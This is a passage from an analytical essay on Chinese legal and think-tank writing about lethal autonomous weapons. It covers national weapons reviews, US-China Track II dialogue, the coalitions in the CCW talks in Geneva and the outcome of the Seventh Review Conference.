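One example is a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them without human approval. No treaty specifically prohibits it, and it carries an ordinary warhead, so the first two questions are easy. The third depends on how often the software is wrong. If, in tests, it mistakes one civilian lorry in every thousand for an armoured vehicle, that error rate may be tolerable in a desert with almost no traffic. Over a motorway that carries 10,000 lorries a day, it would mean about ten mistakes a day. A reviewer could therefore approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use near the motorway. But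 Article 36 does not specify an acceptable error rate, so another state's reviewers could look at the same results and approve the drone for both.

Reviewers of an ordinary weapon can leave much of the judgement about a particular attack to the commander. An autonomous weapon replaces part of that judgement, so reviewers have to test beforehand how it will behave in situations nobody has encountered yet. SIPRI points out that such tests are complex and expensive, and reviewers must also assess the risk of losing control of the weapon.

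### Review as a substitute for a treaty

A state that wants a weapon judges for itself whether the weapon is lawful, and SIPRI noted in 2015 that these national reviews have no international oversight or established standards. Netta Goussac, a legal adviser at the ICRC, complained that Article 36 offers little guidance and that few states have a review procedure, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*. The compendium by Boulanin and Verbruggen describes the procedures of seven European countries, New Zealand and the United States. China's absence does not show that it has no procedure, because the compendium relied on governments' answers to a questionnaire.

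States share even less about the results of their weapons reviews. The advocacy group Article 36 (2016) reported that, by April 2016, six states had briefly outlined their review procedures during the LAWS talks. Other governments can learn very little from such an outline about whether a particular weapon passed, or under what restrictions.

China's diplomats made much the same criticism in their 2016 paper. They granted that reviews had a positive role but said reviews could not resolve the concerns about LAWS, because they vary from state to state and their conclusions are not legally binding. This position contradicts Pan's, and the diplomats also supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS. Lawfare noted that this support was missing from China's paper of April 2018, although the delegation called for a ban a few days later. By 2022 the official position had moved somewhat closer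 to Pan's. In its working paper that year, China asked states to balance "legitimate defense development" against humanitarian concerns, and left all but the most extreme weapons to national measures.

Lawyers who favour reviews reply that states can improve them. In *A Study on the Legal Review Process of New Weapons* (2022), Liao Kuei-Ying, a military judge in Taiwan, recommended learning from the American system, in which officials examine an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. Lawyers and engineers would work on the weapon together, and responsibility would follow the military chain of command. Liao thought such reviews could perhaps even supersede international supervision. On secrecy, SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin argued that openness about procedures could become a "virtuous circle", in which states demonstrate their commitment to the law and help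 others to set up reviews. Li and Xie also wanted national transparency mechanisms, and thought countries with advanced AI should set an example.

These replies address incompetence better than mistrust. Engineers and lawyers who work together will probably find more faults, but a government with a weapon of doubtful legality has the least reason to publish what they found. Reviewers also apply existing law. They first ask whether a treaty prohibits the weapon, and no treaty yet limits autonomy. A treaty that required a recall command or set a maximum error rate would give every state's reviewers the same standard. Li and Xie's convention would do roughly this through its design standards, so a treaty and better reviews would work well together.

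Some later writers in China have continued to argue for binding rules. Gregory Gordon of Peking University told a panel in July 2025 that existing law was insufficient, the ICRC reported. Wang Zhitao of the Central Party School, in *On the Humanitarian Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2024), combined the two approaches, proposing a CCW protocol that would make "meaningful human control" a legal duty, with national and international reviews. An international review would require states to show outsiders how their weapons choose targets.

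## Tsinghua researchers on the coalitions in Geneva and US-China dialogue

On 14 December 2021, the second day of the Sixth Review Conference, Tsinghua CISS published a report by Zhu Rongsheng, an assistant research fellow there. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021) ("The challenges of military AI and options for US-China cooperation") mentions the conference only as where China had presented its position paper the day before. Zhu focused less on a treaty on LAWS than on the danger that AI might draw China and the United States into a war neither wanted. The two governments can also reach an understanding without the consent of every other CCW member.

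### AI and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself, another feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Offensive weapons and misread intentions make the dilemma worse. Zhu describes four ways AI deepens it between China and the United States.

One risk is speed, because if AI cuts decision time to almost nothing, each side has a reason to hand more decisions to machines to avoid being slower. Leaders then have little chance to find out whether the first shot was a mistake. Zhu cites a war game by RAND, an American research institute, in which both countries had deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems in East Asia. With poor communication and a very fast battlefield, the two sides lost control of the crisis and fought a local war.

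The other three concern American conduct. The US Air Force was adding AI to the B-2 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons, even as American officials promised that humans would control nuclear launches. Zhu also thinks the US government wrongly believes China wants to overturn the international order, and that it restricts Chinese technology without a sound policy. His example is the ban on drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The Pentagon later reported finding no malicious code in the drones.

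This is one-sided for an account of a security dilemma, in which each side feels threatened by the other. Zhu lists China among the countries whose militaries are spending more on AI, but he names no Chinese weapon that might reasonably alarm the Americans. The argument about speed is the strongest of the four because it applies to whichever side automates first.

### Restraint, official talks and a shared glossary

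Zhu proposes that China and the United States first agree on limits. Experts had suggested various schemes, some at a forum at Tsinghua ten days earlier. According to Zhu, most would prohibit machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, and would keep AI out of nuclear weapons. He calls mainly on the United States to show restraint and offers China's nuclear policy as a model.

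He also wants US and Chinese officials to discuss military AI directly and explain documents such as the Pentagon's ethical principles and China's position paper to each other. No official channel for this existed in 2021. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement matches the clearest of Zhu's limits, but it is weak evidence of influence, since an American general had publicly said much the same in 2019.

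The third proposal came out of a Track II dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Zhu counts five rounds since June 2019, whereas Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, dates the start to October of that year. The participants compared how Chinese and American scholars define the main terms in AI and found broad agreement, with clear differences over the scope of a few terms. Zhu suggested that scholars from both countries write a joint AI glossary, as they had already done for nuclear security.

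CISS published a glossary of 26 terms in August 2024 and called it an interim result. All 14 members of the working group came from Chinese institutions, and they included Long Kun's former co-author Zhu Qichao and the lawyer Li Qiang. So by 2024 at the latest, the military scholars, the lawyers and the think tank were working together.

The entries on control show why a joint version would be useful. "Human control" (人类控制) means that people can guide, supervise, interrupt or end what a system does. A separate entry covers "purposeful human control" (有目的的人类控制), apparently a rendering of the English "meaningful human control". The working group notes that this is a scholars' concept, not an official military term, and defines it as a person giving the final confirmation at key moments, such as when the system verifies a target and just before it strikes. A loitering munition that attacks by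 itself while an operator watches and can recall it would meet only the first definition. Two governments could therefore both promise "human control" while allowing quite different weapons.

Members of the dialogue have since made more specific proposals. In the Brookings publication, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that both militaries require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when their aircraft intercept each other. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who also worked on the glossary, warns that the human role in many systems is reduced to formal approval, and wants states to be able to show that human control is real. Doing so would face the verification problem that Long and Xu described, and Kahl notes that a military may expose its systems' weaknesses by opening them to inspection.

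### Two coalitions in Geneva

Zhu turned to the CCW talks themselves in January 2023. By then he worked at the Qiyuan Laboratory, and his co-authors were Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Su Shi, an undergraduate at Chang'an University. CISS published their report, *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* (2023) ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"). They asked why states wanted different rules, whereas most Chinese writers on the talks had asked which rules would be best. They used states' papers, 21 interviews with members of national delegations, and notes from six expert group meetings they had observed.

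They describe two opposed groups, both of which took shape in June 2021.

| | US-led group | Group of thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom; South Korea from 2022 | Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay, Venezuela |
| First joint paper | June 2021, by five states | June 2021, by six states |
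| Proposals in 2022 | Principles and good practices | A roadmap and a draft sixth protocol |
| Legal form | Voluntary | Binding |
| Human control | No fixed standard for all situations | Legal requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and explainable |

The US-led group's good practices include human supervision from development through to use, and training for operators. Its members saw no urgent need for anything beyond these practices because they believed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks. The Americans pointed to defensive systems already in service, such as the Patriot missile, as examples of autonomy that helps people aim.

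The thirteen states wanted to prohibit the development, trade, deployment and use of lethal autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. The six founding states had lost patience with the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members were too varied to agree on a strong position.

The authors write that the rich states gradually accepted the term "human control", but their own evidence suggests otherwise. The five-state paper of June 2021 stressed "human judgement", and the United States and Canada still opposed "control" that September. A follow-up by Zhu and Su, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023) ("Trends in the global governance of AI security"), places the good practices in July 2022, but the document is dated 7 March.

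### Why states took these sides

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su give three causes for the split, beginning with capacity for defence research. The United States and its allies have invested in military automation since the 1970s and expect AI to make strikes faster and more precise while reducing their own casualties. Ageing societies have a further reason to automate, because soldiers are becoming scarce and expensive. Poorer states lack the data, money and platforms to compete, so they have more reason to want a ban. This explanation is plausible and close to Long and Xu's account of unequal political will.

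The second cause, negotiating resources, is less convincing. The authors observed that some poor countries sent a single delegate or an intern to meetings, or skipped discussions altogether. An official from a developing country told them that LAWS were not a priority for many governments. They conclude that states with few resources take less part in the argument over human control and are keener on a ban. This evidence supports the first conclusion but is not enough for the second. For that, the authors also cite an interviewee who spoke of resentment towards the rich states, and the role of campaign groups, whose staff some small delegations appoint as advisers. A better explanation may be that a small staff can defend a ban more easily than a detailed standard of "appropriate" control.

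The third cause is the memory of weapons tests. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and Russia said in 2017 that it had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. Palestine's delegation feared that rich countries would likewise develop autonomous weapons and test them elsewhere. Palestine is one of the thirteen, but Syria and the South Pacific island states are not. Kazakhstan is a member and would have been a much better example, since the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons there for four decades, but the report does not mention those tests.

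### The limits of the evidence

The report cites only two of the 21 interviews. Both took place in Geneva in April 2017, months before the expert group first met and four years before either coalition existed. They are evidence of what diplomats thought about the subject at the time, but not of why states formed the coalitions in 2021. The report does not date the other 19 interviews or break them down by country or side. For several statements by delegations in 2022, it relies on Acheson's conference reports for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a ban.

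The two coalitions contain 19 states, a small part of the CCW's membership, and some of the most important other states do not fit the division between rich and poor. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban in December 2021. Three of those five are outside the US-led group. Austria and Ireland are rich but wanted more than a political declaration. The report barely discusses Russia's diplomacy and does not explain why the Review Conference ended without a negotiating mandate.

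The paper places China in neither coalition. Near the end, it describes China, the United States and NATO as tightening supervision of the technology through soft ethical rules. The authors cite China's 2021 position paper but not its July 2022 working paper, which would have put it somewhere between the two groups. China is also a difficult case for the theory. It has the research capacity and diplomats that, according to the theory, lead states to prefer voluntary rules, yet it supports a treaty, though a very narrow one. What a state would lose from a particular ban may predict its position better than its wealth does.

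### Lasers, mines and other routes to rules

Zhu and his co-authors accept that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers might count as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but they warn against drawing a larger lesson from such a limited ban. States gave up little, since they can still build high-energy lasers for purposes such as attacking satellites. A general ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up far more.

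This is a good objection to the thirteen's proposal, but not to the narrow bans that China and Long and Xu favoured.

Zhu, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and Chen Jin made a fuller comparison in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International security challenges and governance of artificial intelligence"). The journal 中国科技论坛 (*Forum on Science and Technology in China*) received the article in April 2022 and published it in March 2023. The four argue that mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers are all fairly easy to define, whereas states still dispute what an autonomous weapon is. They also argue that autonomous weapons are more useful to armies than mines are. Campaigners against mines, they add, had photographs and casualty figures, while nobody had clear evidence of a humanitarian disaster caused by autonomous weapons.

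The last point is true of mines but not of lasers, since states agreed to the laser protocol before there were victims. Public opinion is also less of an obstacle than Zhu suggests. In their March report, Zhu and Su doubt that a ban on military AI has enough popular support, then cite a 2021 poll in 28 countries in which 61.3% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Opposition was lower in China, at 42%. Still, people can oppose a weapon without pressing their governments to act.

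The journal article mainly reviews other people's proposals, which it sorts into three routes. Major powers could negotiate limits, as they did for nuclear weapons. Campaign groups could push for a total ban. Engineers and companies could refuse certain work, as when Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video lapse in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees protested. The researchers expect no single route to prevail soon, because each has opponents and the people involved keep influencing one another. Some engineers, for instance, campaign against AI weapons, while others build them out of patriotism.

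This forecast is so cautious that it is hard to refute, but events so far have been consistent with it. SIPRI found that since 2023 policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general, partly through a series of summits on its responsible use. Zhu and Su had noticed that officials at the first summit, in The Hague, were turning from limits on weapons to standards of conduct. They suspected that strong states preferred this because it let them secure a technical lead before anyone restricted the equipment. The summits have not become the dominant route either. Only 35 of the 85 states at the 2026 summit signed its declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

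The article's most practical suggestion is to start from situations instead of technologies. For example, states might agree on how an AI weapon may attack troops stationed near a dam, where a mistake could flood the towns downstream. That would avoid the dispute over definitions, but an investigator would still have to establish whether the attacker had followed the rule.

### The forecast after the Seventh Review Conference

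Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su predicted in January 2023 that moral pressure from the thirteen and campaign groups might produce a new protocol, but it would probably fall short of strict human control. The Seventh Review Conference left open whether there will be a protocol. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the widely differing proposals before the conference.

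| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

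The expert group must recommend by consensus whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because the group previously had to assemble elements for an instrument and must now write the instrument itself, but under the same consensus rule.

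The coalitions of 2023 had largely given way to a larger group of states. Of the seven states that wanted a protocol within a year, only Panama belonged to the thirteen, and four were rich countries. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists far more states in favour of binding rules than either group had members. The US-led side had also become less united. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to urge CCW members to move to negotiations, with nine abstentions, including China's. The United States voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, but none of its five partners in the good practices did.

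The second half of the forecast has held up better. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements, which the Review Conference then endorsed. The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use, and the ability for people to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not reflect all the group's progress. The ICRC complained that states had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on any prohibitions.

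According to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats had the draft stripped of its requirement for human review of targets selected by AI. Such a review is close to what the CISS glossary calls purposeful human control. The remaining words "where feasible" are weaker than China's condition that people can suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time, because the owner of a munition without a recall command could argue that adding one was not feasible.
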